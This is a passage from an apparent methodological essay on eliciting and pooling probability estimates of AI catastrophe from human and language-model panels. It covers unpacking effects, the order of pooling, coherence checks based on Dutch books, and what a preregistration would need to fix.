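A simple way to describe the pull is as a weighted average of two numbers, the person's considered judgment and the equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this form. If an assessor with a considered judgment of $q$ gives weight $w$ to equal shares, and $m$ of the $n$ listed outcomes are catastrophes, the total for catastrophe is

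$$w\,\frac{m}{n} + (1-w)\,q$$

Suppose a hypothetical assessor gives half weight to equal shares and half to a considered estimate of 10%. The half weight is not a measured effect.

| Outcomes on the list | Equal share for catastrophe | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 30% |
| One catastrophe, four other futures | 20% | 15% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, four other futures | 50% | 30% |
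| Seven kinds of catastrophe, one other future | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| One catastrophe, seven other futures | 12.5% | 11.3% |

The considered judgment is 10% in every row. An author who started with the five-line list would double the estimate by splitting catastrophe into four kinds, without learning anything new about AI. If the list shifts every assessor's estimate in the same way, pooling won't remove the shift. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled answers for the separate lines also need not add up to the pooled answer for the whole.

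Balancing the list doesn't solve the problem, because equal shares across four catastrophes and four other futures give catastrophe a total of 50%, far above this assessor's own estimate.

A weight of 50% is probably too high for most real questions. In Ding and Feldman's data, the differences between the averages correspond to weights of about 15% for the hottest day, 31% for the job offer and 47% for the five-day event. These figures assume that everyone pictured the outcomes the wording suggested, so they may be too low.

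In the survey of AI researchers, the average answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, but the average for the worst of five outcomes was only 9%. If the underlying judgment were the same, a 24% weight on equal shares (50% with two options, 20% with five) would account for the gap. But anyone who gave that weight to a 50% share would answer at least 12% to the direct question, and the median answer was 5%. So most of the researchers cannot have answered this way, though a minority may have.

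The same reasoning limits how strong the pull can be in Kauk's models. If a model answers 10% to a yes/no question, the 50% share can have at most 20% of the weight in that answer, and only if the model's considered judgment is 0%. The pull could still be stronger when a prompt explicitly lists eight outcomes.

### Lists that lower the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability of an event. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes earlier work in which students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but the second starts with causes that few people die from.

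Their own experiment, with 162 students, tested whether the choice of example affects the estimate. In one item, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and estimated how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. In other versions, the wording was "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across the items, the average estimate was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses.

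Two more groups studied a word list that included either the typical or the untypical example, then answered the version without one. Both groups averaged about 55%. Having the example in mind made almost no difference, so the lower judgments came from including it in the description of the event.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people already think of typical cases when they read a general description, so adding a typical case changes little. Adding an untypical one may lower the judgment because people average the strength of the cases instead of adding it. Judgments about Linda, a fictional outspoken philosophy graduate, fit this idea. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people gave, on average, an 83% chance that she was a feminist but only a 60% chance that she was a feminist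 *or* a bank teller, even though adding an alternative can't make an event less likely.

This evidence is limited because the experiment with Sarah had only seven usable items, and the average answer without an example was already above 50%, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe start much lower. Still, support theory's prediction that unpacking never lowers a judgment does not hold in general. A question about AI catastrophe might get a lower estimate with "for example, by taking over weather satellites" added than with "for example, by designing a pandemic", although neither phrase changes the event.

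### Language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether the probabilities that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 gave for the parts of an event added up to the probability they gave for the whole. The test used 24 pairs of events, 12 about English weather and 12 about politics and society in 2025. For each pair, the models were asked separately about several combinations, such as that a day is rainy, that it is cold but not rainy, and that it is rainy or cold.

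The first two of these cannot both happen, and together they make up the third. So for any events A and B, a coherent model's answers satisfy

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

On average, the models' estimates for the separate ways an event could happen added up to more than their estimate for the event as a whole, as people's do. The gap was closer to zero for the larger model in each family, but none of the models was fully coherent.

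Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that every answer is pulled part of the way towards 50%. When probabilities are low, this makes each answer slightly too high, so adding two answers adds two errors while subtracting the whole removes only one. Other combinations of answers support this account, because the errors nearly cancelled when the formula added and subtracted the same number of answers. The result also resembles support theory, but that probably isn't the cause, because the description of the whole, "rainy or cold", already names both conditions and left the models nothing to overlook.

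In a simple version of their model, an assessor whose underlying probability is $\theta$ answers $(1-2d)\theta + d$, where $d$ measures the pull. If an organiser splits the event into $k$ parts, asks about each one separately and adds the answers, the total is

$$(1-2d)\theta + kd$$

If the underlying probability is 10% and the pull is 2 percentage points, the direct answer is 11.6%. The answers for four separate parts add up to 17.6%, and those for ten add up to 29.6%. A minimum answer would have a similar effect, since an assessor that never answers below 1% will give ten routes at least 10% in total, however far-fetched they are.

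All four models are now several generations old, and none of the 24 pairs was about a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't compare a short description with an unpacked one, or a short list of outcomes with a long one. It is a reason to test a current panel for these effects, but it gives no basis for predicting their size on questions about AI risk.

Kauk's prompt also contained a list, because the models had to pick the most likely of four causes as well as give a probability. The causes were not part of the event's description, and in the experiment with Sarah, merely studying an example made almost no difference to people's answers. Rerunning the prompt without the list could show whether the same is true of language models.

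### When a longer list gives a better estimate

An estimate that rises after unpacking may have become more accurate. Someone estimating the chance that a car won't start may have forgotten about the fuel system, and a list that mentions it gives them a reason to raise their estimate. The same could happen if an assessor's estimate of AI catastrophe covers only a machine revolt until the question also lists engineered pandemics or a gradual loss of control. In that case, the original wording produced an estimate that was too low.

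In the heart attack experiment, however, the physicians cannot have forgotten that a patient might live for between one and ten years. Naming that range only drew attention to it, and their average estimates were too high compared with published frequencies. Redelmeier and colleagues still recommend unpacking broad categories, as long as people compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. They especially recommend unpacking the alternatives to the possibility being judged, to reduce overconfidence. For AI catastrophe, that would mean also listing ways it might be avoided, such as developers noticing the problem in time or governments stopping a dangerous project.

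Splitting the same event by date could help to distinguish a useful reminder from an effect of the format. Suppose an organiser asks one set of fresh conversations to divide 100% among four routes to catastrophe by 2100 and "no catastrophe", and another set to divide it among four periods before 2100 and "no catastrophe". Both lists have five lines, but only the routes could include something the assessors had overlooked. If the total for catastrophe rises from 10% to 16% with either list, the routes probably added no information. If it rises to 16% with the routes but only to 11% with the periods, the content of the routes probably caused most of the increase. The routes might have reminded the assessors of real dangers or just made catastrophe easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland seems to have done for the forecasters in 1982.

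## Pooling before or after the steps are combined

When organisers ask about steps or separate outcomes, they get a table of numbers with a row for each assessor and a column for each question. They can combine each row into an answer about the whole event and then pool those answers, or pool each column and then combine the results. The two orders often give different estimates, and can do so even if every assessor is coherent and no wording, list or decomposition affects its answers.

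### Two assessors, two steps

Suppose an attack on a hospital requires a break-in and then the encryption of the files.

| | Break-in | Encryption, given a break-in | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| High assessor | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Low assessor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

The mean of the products is 41%, but the product of the means is 50% × 50%, or 25%.

To see where the gap comes from, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be assessor $i$'s answers for the two steps, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ their means over $k$ assessors. Then

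$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i a_i b_i - \bar{a}\,\bar{b} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})$$

Multiplying out the brackets on the right gives the left side. The right side is the covariance of the assessors' estimates for the two steps, which is positive if assessors who give higher estimates on one step also tend to do so on the other. Here, each assessor is 40 percentage points from the mean on both steps, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

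If the answers had been (90%, 10%) and (10%, 90%), the covariance would be negative. Both products would be 9%, but the product of the means would still be 25%.

More steps can widen the gap. If one assessor gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 10% for each, the mean of the products is 26.6% and the product of the means is 1.6%. The gap is smaller for Carlsmith's and Soares's probabilities for the six premises. Their products, 5.1% and 69%, have a mean of 37%, while averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives 23%.

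The effect on the risk estimate reverses for a list of safeguards that must all hold. If the 90% and 10% answers are for two safeguards, the estimated chance of disaster is 59% when the organisers multiply each assessor's answers before pooling, and 75% when they pool the answers for each safeguard before multiplying.

### How to recover the 41%

The organisers can pool the steps and still get 41%, provided they weight the answers for encryption by each assessor's probability of a break-in:

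$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i} = \frac{0.81 + 0.01}{0.9 + 0.1} = 82\%$$

Multiplying this by the 50% for the break-in gives 41%.

The weights make sense if the organisers think one of the assessors is right but don't know which. A break-in would be evidence for the high assessor, who thought it nine times as likely as the low assessor did. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the high assessor is right rises from 50% to 90%, so the weighted average for encryption is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Averaging the answers for encryption equally leaves out this evidence. This is similar to failing to update on earlier steps, though neither assessor made that mistake.

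Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, credits Dalkey with pointing out in 1975 that averaging probabilities before updating on evidence can give a different result from averaging them afterwards. If the organisers tell both assessors that a break-in has occurred and then average their answers, they get 50% for encryption. If they average first and update the pooled probabilities themselves, they get 82%. The estimate can therefore depend on whether the organisers include a piece of news in the question text or adjust for it afterwards. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, warn that someone could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information.

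### The median and the geometric mean of odds

The median has the same problem, though the pattern differs. If three assessors answer (90%, 20%), (50%, 50%) and (20%, 90%) for two steps, their products are 18%, 25% and 18%, so the median product is 18%. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. The gap can also go the other way. Answers of (90%, 40%), (40%, 90%) and (40%, 40%) have a median product of 36%, while the product of the medians is 16%.

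If an odd number of assessors rank in the same order on every step, the median gives the same estimate whether their answers are pooled before or after the steps are combined, because the same assessor is in the middle each time. The same pattern of disagreement produces a large gap for the mean. If the superforecasters' answers were all coherent and about the same event, their order would have to differ between some of Carlsmith's premises to produce the gap between their overall median and the product of their medians for the premises.

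In the hospital example, using the geometric mean of odds instead of the mean reverses the effect of pooling order. The pooled answer for each step is again 50%, so pooling the steps first gives 25%. Pooling the products, 81% and 1%, gives 17%.

### Adding an outcome to the list

Merging outcomes can also change the pooled estimate. Suppose two assessors both put catastrophe at 20%, but disagree about how things will go well:

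| | Catastrophe | Safe because of regulation | Safe because of technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Assessor B | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Geometric means | 20% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| After rescaling to 100% | 27.4% | 36.3% | 36.3% |

Both assessors give catastrophe 20%. Geometric pooling keeps it at 20% when the only outcomes are catastrophe and safety, but raises it to 27.4% when there are three outcomes. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is lower than their ordinary mean, so pooling shrinks the probabilities of the outcomes on which the assessors disagree. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% then raises the probability of catastrophe.

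Splitting the catastrophe instead lowers the estimate. Suppose A divides the 20% into 18% for one kind of catastrophe and 2% for another, and B does the reverse. The geometric mean for each kind is 6%. With safety at 80%, rescaling gives a total of 13% for catastrophe. An author who knew where the assessors disagreed could therefore raise or lower the estimate by choosing which outcomes to list, without changing anybody's answer about catastrophe.

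Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, therefore define a geometric pool only over a specified partition. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each outcome separately does not avoid the choice of partition. In the three-outcome example, it gives 20%, 33.7% and 33.7%, which add up to 87.5%. Rescaling these to total 100% would put catastrophe at 22.9%, a third possible estimate from the same answers.

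Geometric pooling avoids the mean's problem with updating. Suppose the organisers apply it to the three possible outcomes of the hospital attack: no break-in, a break-in without encryption, and a break-in with encryption. The pooled chance of encryption given a break-in is 50%, just as if they had pooled the answers to that question alone. But the pooled chance of a break-in is 37.5% instead of 50%, so the chance of a break-in with encryption is about 19%. The mean keeps the chance of a break-in at 50% but changes the conditional probability.

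### Which rules survive a change of list

Statisticians have long studied such conflicts, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the competing rules. One requirement from this literature, marginalisation, is that merging outcomes before pooling must give the same result as merging them afterwards. McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to requiring the pooled probability of each event to depend only on the assessors' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List explain its appeal as protection against manipulation, since an organiser should not be able to change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of outcomes.

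By a theorem of Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), a rule that meets the requirement must be a weighted mean with the same weights for every event. The theorem assumes that there are more than two possible outcomes, that the rule turns every combination of coherent opinions into a coherent pooled opinion, and that it keeps any opinion all the assessors share.

The median pools each event separately and keeps any estimate that all the assessors share, so it cannot guarantee coherent probabilities. For example, if three assessors assign three outcomes probabilities of (60%, 30%, 10%), (30%, 10%, 60%) and (10%, 60%, 30%), the median for each outcome is 30%, and the medians add up to 90% instead of 100%.

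The condition about weights is also a practical obstacle, because organisers may want to give each assessor the most weight on its own subject. Suppose one assessor gives three outcomes 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. If the first assessor gets 90% of the weight on the first outcome, the second gets 90% on the third, and the two are weighted equally on the second, the pooled estimates are 56%, 30% and 46%, which add up to 132%.

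The theorem does not apply to averages of conditional probabilities. Averaging the assessors' probabilities of a break-in, and of a break-in followed by encryption, gives consistent estimates of 50% and 41%. The 25% arises because the organiser averages their probabilities of encryption *given* a break-in. Each of these is a ratio of two probabilities, and the mean of the ratios differs from the ratio of the means.

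### Pooling the premises first

There is still an argument for pooling the parts first. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose a premise-based approach, in which a group pools its probabilities for basic events and uses the results to constrain its probabilities for all other events. The alternative, known as conclusion-based in the literature on group judgments, is to pool the answers about the event of interest directly.

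They argue that people usually work out the probability of "rain and heat" from the probabilities of rain and of heat and how the two are related. A group that reasons the same way can give reasons for its conclusion. It also seems odd to ignore what people think about snow and about wind when pooling their answers for "snow or wind".

But the pooled probabilities of the premises don't determine the probability that all of them are true. If the pooled probabilities of rain and heat are both 50%, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The group must also assume how the two are related, or pool estimates of their correlation. Dietrich and List also acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies the basic events, so someone has to decide which events are basic.

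They prove that when a list has at least three premises, a rule that pools each premise separately and respects every unanimous certainty must normally be a weighted mean on those premises. The exception is a list whose events can be ordered so that each implies the next, after negating some of them if necessary. The successive stages of an attack fall under this exception, because reaching a later stage implies having reached the earlier ones. The theorem is also about events rather than conditional probabilities, so it does not directly support averaging the conditional steps in a risk estimate.

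Some methods pool conditional probabilities. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) describes a two-stage method for combining experts' causal models. It ends by pooling the conditional distributions and rebuilding the overall probabilities from them.

### The central bank's vote

The same conflict occurs when people answer yes or no. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank board whose chair wants it to conclude that prices will rise.

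| | Will the economy grow? | Does growth imply inflation? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A direct vote on prices would go against the chair, so he has the board vote only on the other two questions. Both pass, and together they entail that prices will rise. Philosophers call this conflict between the majority's premises and its conclusion the discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) shows that it is an instance of a more general problem not limited to majority voting.

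*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) mentions connecting such votes to probabilities by averaging each column, which here gives 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The two premise averages multiply to 44%, but the average for the conclusion is 33%.

The median can reproduce the dilemma almost fully. If each "yes" becomes 95% and each "no" becomes 5%, and inflation requires growth, the median for each premise is 95% and the product of the medians is 90%. But the members' own products are 90%, 5% and 5%, so their median is 5%. A registered rule that specified only "the median" would allow either 90% or 5%, depending on whether the median was taken before or after multiplying.

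Dietrich assumes that the members' judgments stay the same whatever the chair puts to a vote. If the choice of questions also changed those judgments, as it can for the people and models in the experiments described earlier, the chair would have another way to influence the outcome. Dietrich leaves open whether the chair wants higher interest rates or sincerely believes that inflation is coming.

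The mathematical result applies to yes/no votes on more than one issue. If no change of agenda may reverse a collective judgment, including one that merely follows from the votes, then either one member decides everything or the outcome is the same however people vote. Probabilities avoid this problem if the organiser averages the assessors' complete distributions, because an event then has the same pooled probability on every agenda. Averaging the conditional steps instead does not guarantee this.

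### Why the assessors disagree

The 41% estimate was right on the assumption that one of the two assessors is right about both steps. When they disagree for another reason, pooling their estimates for each step before combining the steps can be more accurate.

Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with no idea of a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The first person should say the chance that the next two tosses both land heads is about 49%, and the second should say about 9%, so the mean is 29%. Averaging their probabilities for heads on the first of those tosses, and for heads on the second given heads on the first, then multiplying the two averages, gives 25.2%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses, half of them heads, would say 25.1%.

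In the coin example, the people disagree because each has seen an unrepresentative part of the evidence, and averaging largely cancels the errors. Taking the mean of the whole answers instead amounts to assuming that the coin is biased towards heads or towards tails. Language models fit neither case neatly, because they learned from overlapping text rather than separate samples, and their disagreements need not mean that one model is right about everything.

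Specialist knowledge is another reason to pool the steps. Suppose an expert on break-ins answers 90% for the break-in step and 20% for the malicious software step, while an expert on malicious software answers 20% and 90%. Both put the whole attack at 18%, so pooling their whole answers gives 18%. If each is right about their own subject, the correct answer is 81%. Dietrich and List call this kind of agreement a "spurious" consensus, because the experts agree on the conclusion but not on the grounds for it.

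Using different weights for different conditional steps never produces an impossible total, as it can for the outcomes in a partition, because any probability of a break-in is compatible with any probability of encryption given a break-in. Pooling steps also lets the organisers use assessors who answered only some of the questions, such as the reviewers of Carlsmith's report who did not give a definite number for every premise.

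The specialist argument is much weaker when the "experts" are personas on a single model. Telling a model it is a malware analyst doesn't necessarily give it knowledge it lacks as a compliance officer. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, personas on the same model disagreed less than the two models did. Organisers would need evidence that an assessor is better at one kind of step before giving it more weight on those steps.

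Pooling whole answers keeps each assessor's reasoning intact. One assessor may give a break-in 10%, on the assumption that only careless hospitals are vulnerable, and therefore give encryption 95% once the attackers are inside. Another may estimate that 90% of hospitals are vulnerable but that encryption would follow at only 20% of those. Their products are 9.5% and 18%. Averaging the steps first gives 50% × 57.5%, or 29%, which is higher than either assessor's estimate because it partly applies the first assessor's 95%, meant only for careless hospitals, to the second's much larger group.

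For a panel of general-purpose models, this makes pooling whole answers the better default. Every assessor answers every step, nobody has shown that the assessors have separate specialities, and the pooled estimate stays within the range of their own estimates.

### How much the order matters on a real panel

With two steps, the order of pooling can change the mean by at most the product of the standard deviations of the panel's answers to each step. If both sets of answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, as those of Kauk's models did, the limit would be 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 23 points, as among the AI researchers, it would be 5.3 points. The order therefore matters less when assessors agree closely, at least for short chains.

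The order of pooling can matter more when the steps are quantities. One of Lorenz and Fritz's two panels expected 27 criminal groups at the hardest tier, and the other expected 175. Suppose the first panel also expected 10 attacks from each group, and the second expected 20. The totals would be 270 and 3,500 attacks, which average 1,885. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average number of attacks per group gives 1,515, about a fifth less.

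### What "take the mean" leaves out

For a single direct question, "take the mean" is nearly a complete pooling rule. With several steps or outcomes, it allows more than one calculation, and someone who has seen the answers could choose between 41% and 25% without breaking the registered rule. The organisers need to specify what they will average, whether they will multiply before or after averaging, and, for geometric pooling, the exact list of outcomes.

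If each assessor is run several times, the organisers also have to choose whether to average over runs before or after multiplying the steps. If an assessor answers all the steps in one conversation, the organisers can multiply the answers from each run and then average the products over runs. If it answers each step in a separate conversation, there is no reason to pair the third run of one step with the third run of another, so it is simpler to average the runs for each step, multiply the averages within each assessor, and pool the products across assessors.

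A complete rule for such a panel might read: "For each assessor, take the mean of five runs for each step and multiply the means. The pooled estimate is the median of the assessors' products." The organisers can also publish the estimate from pooling each step across assessors before multiplying, since it requires no new answers, but they should state which estimate is the main one before they collect any answers.

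## Checking and constraining the choice of question

A registered pooling rule fixes how the panel's estimates are combined, but the author still chooses the question. One way to test how much that choice matters is to ask the same panel several logically related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. The check doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it works even for the probability of a catastrophe.

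### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against them. In their example, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The last range is the first two combined, so its probability should have been 78.33%.

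A trader can profit from this with three bets that each pay a third of a dollar. The trader buys the bets on the two narrow ranges for a total of 26.11 cents and sells the bet on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow bets pays what the trader owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays, so the trader keeps 1.11 cents in either case.

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The general measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee with stakes that total at most $1:

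$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{\text{outcomes}}\ \sum_i b_i\,(z_i - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $z_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_i$ is the stake, which is negative when the trader sells. The result is zero if the probabilities are coherent. Otherwise it is the smallest number such that changing each probability by at most that much can make them coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 1.11 percentage points and lowering that of the wide range by 1.11 makes the three coherent, and no set of changes that are all smaller would do so.

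### What the stock forecasts showed

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, using many variations of the prompt. They tested most of the variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had seemed unusually coherent in early trials.

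The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. So for the Mistral model, at least one of the 14 answers typically had to change by about 20 points for the set to be coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were usually also more accurate, although some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

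Questions that linked two stocks or two days raised incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same. This suggests that chains of conditional steps may have the same problem, because they depend on the same kind of link.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%, also raised incoherence, in some cases roughly tenfold. One of the largest increases came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even useful information could make the answers less coherent. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but instructions to count those frequencies reduced it, as did a news headline about the company. Adding a paragraph of background to a risk question may therefore change both the level and the coherence of the panel's answers.

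The check also worked on returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit at those horizons was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, three to four times the next-day figure. The prompts also differed in other ways, so distance in time may not explain the difference.

### Checks on everyday forecasting questions

An earlier study had applied similar checks to more varied questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a model write logically related versions, and tested ten rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke these three often:

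| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional probabilities fit the others | 41% | 66% |

An answer counted as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The average negation violation on the forecasting-site questions was much worse, equivalent to 50% and 75%, though a few extreme cases could account for much of that average. Unlike most of the rewording experiments described earlier, this one recorded probabilities, so it shows directly that rewording can change a forecast. Some of the violations may come from random variation between runs or flaws in the machine-written paraphrases, and the rates don't show whether different models move in the same direction.

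Paleka and colleagues also use a logarithmic score, which weights contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an assessor gives extinction 1% and survival 95%. The total is only 4 points short of 100%, but the survival answer implies a 5% chance of extinction, five times the direct answer. These answers score 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01. Answers of 50% and 54% add up to 4 points too many, but score only 0.0016. The Dutch-book profit is 2 cents in both cases, so the logarithmic score is probably more useful than the profit for catastrophe questions.

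More consistent models were generally more accurate, but the relationship depended on the consistency rule. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for the conditional probability rule on the forecasting-site questions, but −0.36 for the negation rule on the news questions, where models with more violations were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then asked a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for the probabilities of an event and its negation, and moved both answers to the nearest pair that sums to 1. The adjusted forecasts contradicted each other less, but they were not reliably more accurate or reliably better on other consistency checks.

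### What a coherent answer can still get wrong

An assessor that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) therefore describes a clean result as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

Incoherent answers can be well calibrated. In one of Kato's examples, an event happens half the time. A forecaster always gives it 0% or 100% and is always right, but always gives its negation 50%. The negation also happens half the time, so both sets of answers are well calibrated, although every pair adds up to 50% or 150% rather than 100%.

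Over many questions, though, calibrated answers must be consistent with each other on average, as they are here. Kato built on this idea to show, without using any correct answers, that several classifiers had average calibration errors of at least 3 to 19 percentage points. The method needs a long series of similar questions, which an organiser asking about a single catastrophe doesn't have.

A check also depends on the logical relation that the organiser supplies. Kato warns that if the relation is entered wrongly, the check produces a valid result about the wrong thing. For example, if a list treats an optional step as necessary, an assessor can seem to contradict itself even though the mistake is in the list.

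Measured incoherence never falls as an organiser adds questions, so someone can make a panel look coherent by asking it very few. The organiser therefore needs to register the set of checks along with everything else. The organiser cannot use any check to decide which event to ask about.

### Repeating, multiplying and combining questions

A simple way to try to make an assessor's answers more coherent is to ask each question several times and average the results. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five runs improved coherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five and averaging cannot remove a contradiction that an assessor repeats every time.

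Another idea is to ask for several weighted estimates, in the hope that the model will consider more possibilities. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared this with asking for one number. Of 45 preregistered tests, some of which examined other effects, 11 confirmed an effect in a definite direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum that Jhang had declared worth noticing, and in that case asking for several estimates made the judgments worse. After learning that an event had happened, GPT-OSS-120B should have given it a probability of 100%, but asking for five estimates increased its average shortfall by 10.7 points. Asking for five estimates encourages the model to vary its answers, and answers that differ from 100% can only be lower. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same request reduced the shortfall by 4.2 points.

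In a later experiment, asking the model for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points, while using or ignoring those weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The request itself had altered the estimates, so an organiser who switches to a weighted mean changes more than the pooling rule, because the template has to ask for the weights.

Putting related questions in one conversation had a far stronger effect. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 stock questions together, its incoherence nearly disappeared. Pairing each event with its negation also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on only one model. Jhang found a similar tendency in four model setups. When the questions were asked in separate conversations instead of one, the probability given to two events both happening was 2.3 to 3.4 points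 higher relative to the probability of the less likely event.

More coherent answers are not necessarily better. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on a curve and asked for its height at other places, either one place per conversation or all in one reply. The joint replies formed more coherent curves, but they fitted the given points and the stated type of curve less well. Joint querying also weakened the effect of a warning that many curves would fit. Separate querying usually did better when the predictions guided a search for the best settings. Lei and Cooper conclude that the two procedures elicit different beliefs. Predicting a curve is a different task from estimating the probability of an event, but the result is a reason not to choose joint querying just because its answers are more coherent.

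Asking about the steps and the whole event in the same conversation also weakens the coherence check, because the assessor can adjust one estimate to match the other. The list of steps may itself influence the direct answer. Separate conversations are the better default for the main estimate, with a joint version as a registered comparison.

### What a registration would have to fix

The organisers would need to publish the following before any assessor gives a number:

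- the exact question text, including background facts, examples and apparently harmless remarks;
- the resolution criteria, and for events that nobody could score, examples of what counts;
- every step or outcome, in order, and which questions share a conversation;
- the formula that combines the steps, and whether pooling comes before or after it;
- the related questions for the coherence check;
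- a rule for correcting a question that turns out to be ambiguous.

Much of this is ordinary practice with human experts. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, published *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), which requires a working group to settle the risk model and define all its parameters before the experts answer anything. A steering group then prepares the procedure, and a third group questions the experts. Each stage ends with a document that others can review before the next stage starts. EFSA also expects a record of each expert's judgments, without names, and of how the judgments were combined. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes the process as "systematic, documented and reviewable". People running a fixed panel could divide the work in a similar way by not showing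 the panel's answers to the person who writes the question.

In EFSA's worked example, a working group needs to know how much a harmful bacterium found in imported food multiplies between the border and the consumer. The group asks the experts for one overall growth rate rather than decomposing the journey into stages. It records its reason, which is that the journeys are too varied and consist of too many short trips.

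In *Review of SEE guidelines*, five guidelines recommend clear and well-defined questions, but guidelines differ on the format of the answer. Three recommend asking for frequencies and two advise against asking for probabilities, while others accept both. Because there is no standard format, an organiser has good reason to register the one chosen.

The clairvoyance test is a common way to find vague questions. The question's writer imagines someone who knows everything that will happen but not what the writer meant. If this person would have to ask what the question means, the question isn't ready. "Will there be an AI catastrophe by 2100?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a bloodless takeover counts.

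A question can pass the checks and still be the wrong one, as with the ransom question in Lorenz and Fritz's study, whose literal meaning differed from the intended one. The question's author should therefore also write down what the answer is for and the formula it will be used in.

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists repeated testing and refinement among the key issues in designing an elicitation. With a fixed panel, this conflicts with the need to stop question writers from rehearsing their wordings on the assessors. A pilot that collects no numerical estimates avoids most of this problem. Each assessor explains in its own words what quantity it is being asked to estimate, and the writer revises the question until the explanations match the intended meaning.

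Some misreadings will survive the pilot, so the organisers might be allowed to correct a question, but only to match the meaning they recorded in advance. They would also have to look for the same fault in every other question, including those with unsurprising answers, rerun the whole panel on the corrected text, and publish both results. Jhang's study shows that a registered plan can accommodate public changes. Jhang published the plan before the main data collection, added a dated note two days later when the software for one model changed, and recorded later decisions about stopping in a second note. Jhang also disclosed a departure from the plan, so readers can judge whether it matters.

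### An illustration with two opposed authors

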